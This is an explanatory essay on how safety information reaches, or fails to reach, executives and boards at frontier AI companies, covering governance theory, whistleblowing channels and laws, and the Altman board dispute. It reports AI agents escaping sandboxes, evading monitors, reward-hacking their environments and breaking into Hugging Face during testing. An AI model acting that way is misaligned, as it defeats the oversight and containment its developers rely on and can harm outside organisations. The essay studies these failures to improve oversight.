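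A board can therefore weaken its own supervision by being strict. In Adams and Ferreira's theory, shareholders may do better with directors who are friendlier to management, because those directors are at least well informed. If an AI company's board insisted on approving every use of an unreleased model for research, the chief executive might stop mentioning early ideas and bring the board only finished plans that would be hard to abandon.

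This differs from Crawford and Sobel's explanation because the executive withholds information to keep the freedom to decide, and so would tell the board everything about a project if the board could not block it. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, they said he had not been consistently candid with them. Their statement does not establish that the complaint was fair or, if it was, why he was not candid.

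Not all economists expect executives to want weak boards. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* presents a theory in which both the executive and the board may have private information. A powerful chief executive who nominates the directors may then want more monitoring than the shareholders do. But the paper concludes, much as Adams and Ferreira do, that rules that strengthen a board's compliance role can do harm.

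Adams and Ferreira's argument assumes that executives value the board's advice enough to share information in order to get it. That may be true when a board discusses a merger, but it is less likely when the subject is whether a model has learned to recognise its tests, because most directors could teach the company's own researchers little about that. Even a friendly board might then hear little unless someone is obliged to tell it. However, the theory also assumes that the board has only one source of information, and directors who can question safety staff or outside evaluators do not have to rely on the chief executive's goodwill.

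### The right to decide and real control

Information can also reach the people in charge without making much difference. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a proposal will often approve it, because the subordinate who made it knows more and their aims overlap enough. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

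In their theory, both the superior and the subordinate put effort into finding out which projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who succeeds chooses their own favourite project, and one who fails accepts the subordinate's proposal, if there is one. If neither learns enough, no project goes ahead. So the superior's knowledge determines the choice with probability E, and the subordinate's with probability (1 − E)e.

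Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company's leadership has a 20% chance of learning enough to judge a release plan independently, while the staff who prepared it have a 90% chance. The staff's recommendation then decides 72% of cases. If the leadership has so many decisions to make that its chance falls to 5%, the share rises to about 86%, even though the leadership keeps all its powers.

Closer scrutiny can leave the leadership worse off, because staff who expect to be overruled more often have less reason to investigate. Suppose the plans that staff prefer are worth, on average, 60% as much to the leadership as its own favourites. With the original figures, the leadership gets about 63% of the greatest possible benefit. If it raises its own chance of being informed to 50% and staff work as hard as before, it gets 77%. But if staff investigate so much less that their chance of learning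 enough falls below about 44%, the leadership gets less than the original 63%, even before counting the extra time it has spent.

Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that move real authority downwards, including urgent decisions and having several superiors instead of one. They add that directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. All could apply to a frontier developer racing to release a model. When OpenAI's leadership followed an internal recommendation on Astra's safeguards, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether the leaders had examined the evidence or just trusted the people who had.

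The theory also implies that subordinates whose aims are far from their superior's may tell a superior with formal authority less, because they fear how that person would use the information. If their aims are close, being subordinate may encourage them to tell more. Giving an executive a formal veto could therefore lead the safety team to report more or fewer of its findings, depending on how much it trusts the executive.

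A training run or a long test continues unless someone stops it, so a superior who knows nothing about it has effectively approved it. The assumption in Aghion and Tirole's theory that nothing happens when nobody is informed therefore fits AI development particularly badly.

### Losses that nobody intended

In each explanation so far, someone benefits from another person's ignorance, or at least would rather not spend time reducing it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, used the term structural secrecy for information that disappears without anyone having to conceal it, because of how an organisation is built and normally works. Each team sees its own part of a problem. Summaries get shorter as they move upwards, and people learn from a routine that has worked many times which signals they can ignore.

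Information seems to have stopped before it reached those who decide in the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May 2026 that models under test were reaching the open internet from their sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face followed two weeks later.

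The on-call staff had received a warning and chosen not to stop the test, but more senior people may never have received it. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If the people handling the June alert did not know that, they had less reason to expect the agents to go further. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* described the May episode as a failure by OpenAI's teams to raise the alarm. That fairly describes what happened, but the teams may not have seen anything alarming in it at the time.

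Ordinary reluctance to pass on bad news could produce the same sequence. In an experiment published in 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave students a telephone message to pass on to a stranger. The students were more likely to mention the news itself when it was good. They had not caused the bad news and had no career to protect, so people may hold back even when nobody would punish them.

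Small losses add up in a hierarchy. Suppose that each of four managers passes on 95% of good news and 80% of bad news. Then about 81% of the good news reaches the chief executive but only 41% of the bad, which makes the ratio of good news to bad about twice what it should be. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each manager decides independently and that there is only one route upwards. At an AI company, an automated monitor may page someone directly, and safety researchers may be keen to report a dangerous capability because finding it is their job, though they have less reason to be keen to report a flaw in their own tests.

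The amount of information is a separate obstacle. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included escapes from sandboxes and attempts to avoid monitors. The count came from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts and incidents in which testers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

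The number is less surprising given how much the companies test. Mills reported that they conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of adversarial tests. The tasks in those tests were impossible to solve without escaping, so the rate does not apply to the model's ordinary work.

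Suppose a company has 30,000 recorded incidents, of which 30 are serious. An automated filter finds 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will pass on 27 serious incidents and about 1,500 others, so fewer than one in fifty of the cases staff read will be serious. After several weeks of false alarms, staff may well start closing cases quickly. Executives cannot read all 1,500, so they have to rely on someone else to decide which few deserve their attention.

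Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the volume of logs as one reason for the slow pace of the company's disclosures. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quoted him as saying that the company was trying to gain a clear understanding from "petabytes of agent activity logs" and to work with the affected organisations. This explanation is plausible, but it would also be convenient for a company that wanted to delay. Automated review can cover far more of the logs than people can, but it would not have been enough in June, when the tool raised an alert and the people who investigated it let the test continue.

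Information can also get lost after publication. Mills wrote that the incidents had occurred both in internal testing and in the real world. Mother Jones, summarising her report, described them as behaviour that the companies bring about for internal safety testing. Someone who read only the summary would have missed the real-world incidents, which are more worrying. There is no reason to think that anyone meant to hide them.

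CyberScoop reported that OpenAI staff will now hear of detected problems within 30 minutes, and that work will pause automatically if a problem is not resolved. This deals with the difficulty in applying Aghion and Tirole's theory, since work will no longer continue just because nobody has decided to stop it. The change will help less if frequent pauses lead staff to mark alerts as resolved without much investigation.

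### Telling the causes apart

An investigator who knows only that information never reached the decision-makers can rarely tell why, but the company's records should differ depending on the cause.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | The sender had precise figures but reported broad categories, and gave more detail to people with similar aims |
| Deliberate ignorance | Staff proposed a useful test and managers declined it, even though they could afford it |
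| Withheld results | Unpublished results are worse than published ones, and outsiders could not tell that the tests had taken place |
| Fear of a strict board | The executive was more open with directors who could not block the plan, or became less open when the board gained powers |
| Weak real authority | Decision-makers had the documents but little time, asked few questions and hardly ever changed a recommendation |
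| Structural secrecy | Different teams held different parts of the picture, and useful good news got lost as well as bad |
| Reluctance to report bad news | Good news travelled up the same route intact, while warnings became milder in each draft |
| Volume | The information was in the logs, but nobody had opened the relevant entry |

Some of these explanations overlap. A company may choose a reporting structure because it keeps unwelcome facts away from executives, in which case structural secrecy is partly deliberate. Leaders may also rarely change recommendations because staff are good at their jobs and know what their superiors want. It would be stronger evidence that information wasn't reaching leaders if they approved a plan and later said they would have rejected it because of facts that were already in the documents.

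The most useful records of OpenAI's early warnings would be the notes of the team that saw the agents reach the internet in May, the on-call staff's reasons for letting the evaluation continue, and any messages to their managers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events took place that week, but both warnings came earlier.

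## What do staff know, and can they pass it on?

OpenAI employees saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. How widely employees can share such warnings depends partly on how much of the company's work they are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

### How companies divide access

OpenAI could hardly have kept o1 secret for ten months without compartmentalisation, because too many people would have known the details. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a guide for staff who want to report a problem, misconduct includes improper access to systems, use of unauthorised communication channels, and disclosure of confidential information to outsiders, including the media. Even when an employee reports a concern, OpenAI shares the details only with people who need to know them.

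Access to the models also widens in steps. Anthropic and OpenAI ran alignment checks on Mythos Preview and Astra before wider internal use. These were safety measures, but they also temporarily limited how many people could see how each model behaved. The evidence for Google DeepMind is indirect. Some of its current or former staff signed a 2024 letter complaining about broad confidentiality agreements, but those agreements cover what staff can tell outsiders, so the letter is little help in determining who sees what inside the company.

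Companies limit access largely because they fear theft. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model, according to a New York Times report of 29 September reprinted by DT Next. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, said the flaw could have given him full access to Slack, where he could have read OpenAI staff's messages to each other. An intruder can learn more from such messages when staff discuss their work freely.

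But when fewer people can see a project, fewer might notice a mistake in it. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of enabling a theft, and a 1% chance of spotting a serious flaw in the project's safety tests. With 50 people, the chance of a theft is about 5% and the chance that somebody spots the flaw is about 39%. With 200 people, the figures are 18% and 87%. With 2,000, somebody will almost certainly spot the flaw, but the chance of a theft is 86%.

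These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats everyone as equally observant. A company that chose its extra readers for their skill at testing could get most of the benefit with far fewer people. It could also share some material more widely than the model itself, since a note on how closely staff monitor a test is worth much less to a thief.

Limited access can also make a warning easier to dismiss. OpenAI tells staff in its policy that safety concerns are often best discussed through normal business channels, because resolving them can require a lot of context. That's reasonable, but an employee who has seen only one team's tests may lack that context, and a manager who has it can reject the warning on those grounds.

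### The warnings about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, according to the Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (published elsewhere as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*). The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models while OpenAI tested what they could do. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

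The reporters saw the messages, so the story doesn't rest only on what people remember. The employees spoke anonymously because they weren't authorized to discuss sensitive matters publicly. Two employees also said staff had been raising concerns about model testing for months. According to other messages the Times saw, staff had asked about weaknesses in the type of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees said the company dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly.

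OpenAI employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. They said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The report doesn't name the executives who answered the e-mails, so it's unclear whether Brockman or Stuckey was among them.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company was committed to safety and took any security concern seriously. He said it had internal channels for safety issues and had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The Times did not quote him denying the e-mails.

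Some of the outside researchers disputed the claim that OpenAI had acted immediately. Hacktron's researchers said that OpenAI at first objected to their approach, and Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, said that his team's report of a serious flaw made no progress in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. He said that they were all responsive and that OpenAI fixed the flaw.

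The Times disclosed in the report that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny. The lawsuit is a reason to read the report carefully, but a weak reason to doubt that the messages exist. A bigger difficulty is that outsiders can't read the whole exchange. The executives may have given other reasons, or may have thought that the existing monitoring was good enough.

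If the report is right, the case belongs under "told but not acted on", but only for the executives who received the e-mails, and only for the fact that staff thought the monitoring of tests was inadequate. The report doesn't show that those executives expected a model to break out, or that Altman knew of the warning. Acting on the warning might not have prevented the attack, since the on-call staff let the evaluation continue even after the June alert.

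Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September that OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that he demanded, by 1 October, records of how the company had handled such behaviour. Those records could show who else received the warnings.

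### Routes inside OpenAI

An OpenAI employee whose manager does not resolve a concern can go to the company's Compliance team or use its Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that OpenAI opened in April 2024. The October 2024 version of the policy bans staff from trying to find out who has used the line anonymously. Compliance consults experts and may pass a safety concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's safety and security committee.

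Under the 2026 policy, Compliance has to check that the right people are making a safety decision and that they have enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It could help when a finding has not reached the executives. It would have helped the two employees in the Times report less, because Compliance could have concluded that the right executives already knew of the concern and had made their decision.

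AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, saw some improvement in OpenAI's revised policy. It thought a separate category for safety concerns partly resolved earlier confusion about what staff could report, though it couldn't tell whether the experts would come from inside or outside the company. It also noted new deadlines, including two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to provide an update. But those deadlines are in OpenAI's procedure for misconduct. For an anonymous safety concern, OpenAI promises only that Compliance will follow up and tell the employee when the review is over.

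In September 2026, OpenAI added a route that can end in publication. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* reported that after a group of researchers publicised another incident, the company conceded on X that it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents. Existing rules would have missed some of these incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that misbehaviour with no security breach and no measurable harm fits none of the reporting categories in the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

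Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described the process that OpenAI announced on 16 September. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer |

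OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. It may also delay publishing details because of security, legal duties or an obligation to let an affected company fix a flaw first. An employee who wants disclosure but loses the argument can appeal to senior leadership, so executives still make the final decision. OpenAI says it prefers transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain.

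These targets are much faster than what came before. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September had happened the previous October. But the process covers only things that models have already done. An employee who thinks a test lacks monitoring and wants to prevent an incident would have to use the older channels.

There is little evidence so far of how well the process works. The week after announcing it, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. According to the Press Trust of India, this happened on 20 September, and OpenAI had published its account by 25 September, within the six-day target. The Times report doesn't mention an employee flagging the case, so the new process may not have contributed to the speed. The process also depends on employees noticing incidents, and a review of past activity found other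 unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time.

### The dispute over leaving OpenAI

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity (a share in the company that he had already earned). AIWI found that employees who did not sign had apparently faced losing their vested equity since 2017.

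The second ban made silence misleading. As in Dye's theory of withheld results, outsiders could not tell a former employee who had nothing to report from one who had promised to say nothing, and they didn't know that such promises were common.

After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the terms, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Altman announced the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI confirmed this in a memo to former employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes this outcome to press coverage, with little help from the law.

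In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Verge Today reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws fell short because they protected reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. They called on companies to drop non-disparagement terms, set up an anonymous way to report problems, let staff take concerns to the public, and not retaliate against those who did.

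OpenAI has since met part of this with a 2026 policy that bans retaliation and lets staff report to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first. But the policy still lists leaks to the media as misconduct. It also bans taking documents out of the company's systems, except where the law protects this, so an employee who wants to back up a warning with documents may first need a lawyer.

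Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that other staff take such a case as a warning, because almost nobody can prove what the motive was.

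### What the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and laws for private-sector staff mostly cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's covers more.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, specifically protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. The European Union has a general whistleblower directive, and the U.S. Congress is considering a Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

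| Law | Who is covered | Which disclosures count | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, and superiors or certain colleagues with power to investigate |
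| EU Directive 2019/1937, in force | Current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members and others | Possible breaches of EU law that the directive covers | The company; national or EU authorities; the public, in limited circumstances |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not in force | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI; AI-related breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, and superiors or colleagues with power to act |

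SB 53 sets the highest bar for a warning about danger. Sayidali and colleagues put its threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who saw a model read colleagues' private messages without permission would have trouble arguing that the incident met that threshold. SB 53 also excludes many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who maintains servers and has no safety duties.

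The federal bill would cover that engineer, and the danger need only be substantial and specific. But read literally, the bill protects reports about a failure to respond to a danger, so the first employee to discover and report one might have to argue that someone had already failed to respond. Sayidali and colleagues read the bill more broadly, as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger. An employee reporting a security lapse that could lead to theft would not have to show a danger to the public.

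Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if there was no final decision within 180 days, sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back and twice the lost pay, with interest. No contract could take these rights away, and the bill would also ban retaliation after someone has left, so it would probably have helped Kokotajlo. But it offers no reward for reporting, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains, unlike the US securities regulator's programme for reports of fraud.

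SB 53 would protect the two employees in the Times report for their e-mails to executives only if they had safety duties and reasonably believed that the weak monitoring posed a catastrophic risk or violated the act. The federal bill would fit their case better, because they say that the company failed to respond to a danger. Neither lists journalists among the people to whom employees may disclose information.

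EU law sometimes protects public disclosures. According to OpenAI's summary in the appendix to its policy, this protection may apply if the company or an authority has received a report and failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The two employees could have relied on this protection only if EU law applied to them and their concern involved a possible breach of that law.

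Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the committee that handles labour law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. That bill was still pending on 5 November. The defence bill was also unfinished on 17 November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

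Congress could also weaken existing protections for staff. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a package in the House of Representatives would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If the package also replaced SB 53's protections for staff, employees in California would depend on whatever protections the federal rules offered.

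### What staff can signal in public

Staff can also speak publicly without revealing confidential results. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported that more members of Congress reacted to these warnings than to earlier ones from staff, and that some of those members seldom take part in debates about AI.

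Hubinger's statement gave legislators an informed person's opinion, but nothing they could check. He may have based it on unpublished tests, or on arguments that anyone can read. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter from staff in July 2026, has the same problem. A signature is evidence that an employee is worried enough about the pace of development to say so openly, which may hurt their career. It doesn't show what the employee has seen, which model caused the worry, or whether executives had already heard the same warning.

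The number of signatures is also hard to interpret. Some colleagues may have declined to sign because they disagreed, and others because they feared for their jobs. Signatories from different teams may have seen different evidence, or may all have read the same internal document. To learn which, a legislator would have to question them individually, and the federal bill would protect them if they answered.

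## What have boards been told, and what are they entitled to?

Company directors can ask an employee what he or she has seen, whereas a legislator has to call that employee as a witness. Directors can also replace a chief executive whose answers they don't trust. But they can ask only about things they have heard of. The best evidence on what boards hear concerns OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, because many of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of the company's co-founders.

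### OpenAI's board before November 2023

The nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI had six members when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023: Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the independent directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Musk's suit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission, and his lawyers used the former directors' complaints to attack Altman's honesty.

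| Witness | Position at the time | Where the account comes from | Ties that may affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director from 2021 | Podcast in May 2024, not under oath; video deposition shown to the jury in May 2026, under oath | Voted to dismiss Altman and left the board when he returned |
| Tasha McCauley | Director from 2018 | Video deposition, under oath | The same |
| Shivon Zilis | Director from 2020 to 2023 | Live testimony on 6 May 2026, under oath | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
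| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Video deposition, under oath | Now runs another AI company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Deposition on 1 October 2025 and live testimony on 11 May 2026, both under oath | Helped dismiss Altman, then backed his return; estimates his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Live testimony on 12 May 2026, under oath | Defendant |

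Toner and Zilis agree that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first. Toner said on the podcast, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Live trial notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report that she repeated this in her deposition and said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

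Managers may have thought ChatGPT's release too small to mention to the board, since its reception surprised the people who built it. But Toner concluded from her time on the board that Altman was not motivated to help directors oversee the company.

Her complaints about safety information are more serious. On the podcast, she said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Under oath, she said he had not given directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products (Local News Matters, 2026). Two episodes she described involved the Deployment Safety Board, a group that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release.

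In one of them, Toner learned after GPT-4's release that Microsoft had released a version without the group's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. But according to a report on McCauley's deposition, reposted by SarkariForms, she described the launch in India of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. In that account, Altman wrongly said that OpenAI's legal department had told him the launch needed no review.

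The two reports may describe different events, or one may have merged two events. The difference affects who was at fault. If Microsoft released GPT-4 on its own, OpenAI's executives may also have found out late, whereas a false claim of legal clearance would be Altman's responsibility.

Toner also testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without review by the safety group, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. Murati similarly said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the group. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. If Toner and Murati are right, the directors received a false assurance, which can do more harm than silence because it gives them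 a reason to stop asking.

### A memo made of second-hand evidence

Sutskever describes the same episode in a 52-page memo he wrote for the independent directors in 2023. He begins it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the partial *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, including all those in the section on the safety group. In that section Sutskever, who had not spoken to OpenAI executive Jason Kwon, accuses Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion.

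Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety group, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He had previously thought he knew, based on second-hand information. His view changed because he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", not because of new facts. He now regards second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

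Kwon's opinion thus passed through Altman, Murati and Sutskever before it reached the independent directors, who could have called Kwon directly. The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but Sutskever doesn't know whether the directors did, and he didn't recall discussing it with them. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Sutskever also kept information from part of the board. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing e-mail, because he thought Altman would make their discussions "disappear" if he heard about them. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. So directors may have gone months without hearing a senior colleague's concerns because of who else was on the board.

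### Altman's answer, the review and the verdict

Altman told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026). He said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations, and he criticised the way the board had removed him. He also rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

Some of the witnesses against Altman had still wanted him to run the company. Murati testified that he was creating chaos and at times deceived her and others, but she opposed his removal and thought the board's process had been neither trustworthy nor transparent. Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he feared the company would collapse. Their support for his return makes it harder to dismiss their evidence as motivated by a grudge, although they might have wanted him back because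 they feared losing the company more than they minded his conduct.

After Altman's return, a committee of new directors had the law firm WilmerHale investigate his dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the conclusions in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or letting him respond.

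These conclusions contradict Toner less than they may seem to, since she has also said that the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, and that no technical advance had frightened it. OpenAI's summary doesn't settle whether the directors had good reason to distrust him or what he had told them about safety reviews. Zilis testified that what worried her most about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, but he said he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

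The trial also left these questions open, including whether Altman misled the board. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, DW reported, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

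The participants agree on much of what happened. Sutskever confirms that he wrote the memo, and nobody disputes that the board cited a lack of candour when it dismissed Altman. Toner and Zilis give the same account of ChatGPT's release, and neither Wang nor Ortutay and O'Brien quote Altman denying it. The participants disagree mainly about Altman's intentions, whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, and whether he misrepresented the lawyers' advice. On the last point, the safety group's minutes and Kwon's account would be better evidence than anyone's opinion of Altman's character.

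### What companies now promise their boards

In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman, who had been on the original committee, was not on the new one. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns.

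The committee gained firmer rights in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it can halt a release even when a model is below OpenAI's risk thresholds. Kolter is not on the company's board, but he can observe its meetings and receive the information its directors get.

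The committee's clearest power is over releases, but a dangerous event can happen long before one. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test. A committee that expects a briefing before each major launch might have had no scheduled briefing on the June alert, and delaying a product would not have stopped the agents. Directors also need to hear promptly about serious alerts from tests and internal use.

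The table summarises the companies' own frameworks, published between 2024 and 2026. Companies may also brief directors in ways they do not publish.

| Company | Who writes the assessment and who decides | What triggers it | Contact between directors and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff write it, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides | A major release; the committee can also ask for reports | Leaders brief the committee; Compliance can pass on staff concerns |
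| Anthropic | Staff write it; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Since 2026, mainly the calendar, with a Risk Report every three to six months | Mostly through those two officers; complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a director |
| Google | Google DeepMind's staff assess the model and internal councils approve the response | A model reaches an early-warning threshold | No set route |
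| Meta | Staff assess the model and senior managers decide | Risk assessment during development and before release | No set route |
| xAI | Staff test the model, and each main risk has an assigned owner | Testing before release | No set route |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the committee require information from the leadership, and lets the board reverse the leadership's decisions. Directors would therefore normally get their reports from the executives whose decisions they are checking. They could speak to a researcher instead, but they would need to know which one to ask, and the researcher would need to feel safe answering.

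Directors also need to understand what they are told. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified that she had worried about this after Altman's return because the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Kolter's appointment partly addressed that concern, since he has studied ways to get around language models' safeguards.

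Anthropic has a second group of overseers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the Trust to eventually choose most of the board, and must notify it before certain actions that could greatly change the company. But choosing directors is a slow way to respond to a safety finding, so the trustees' influence on any one model depends on how well they and the directors they choose are informed.

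Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, before going ahead with a model, the company had to tell the board and the Trust of its decision and give them the underlying capability report and any feedback on it. The version in force since February 2026 relies more on regular Risk Reports. A regular schedule makes it harder for management to avoid reporting by deciding that nothing has happened, but a serious result could go unreported for months unless the company had another duty to report it.

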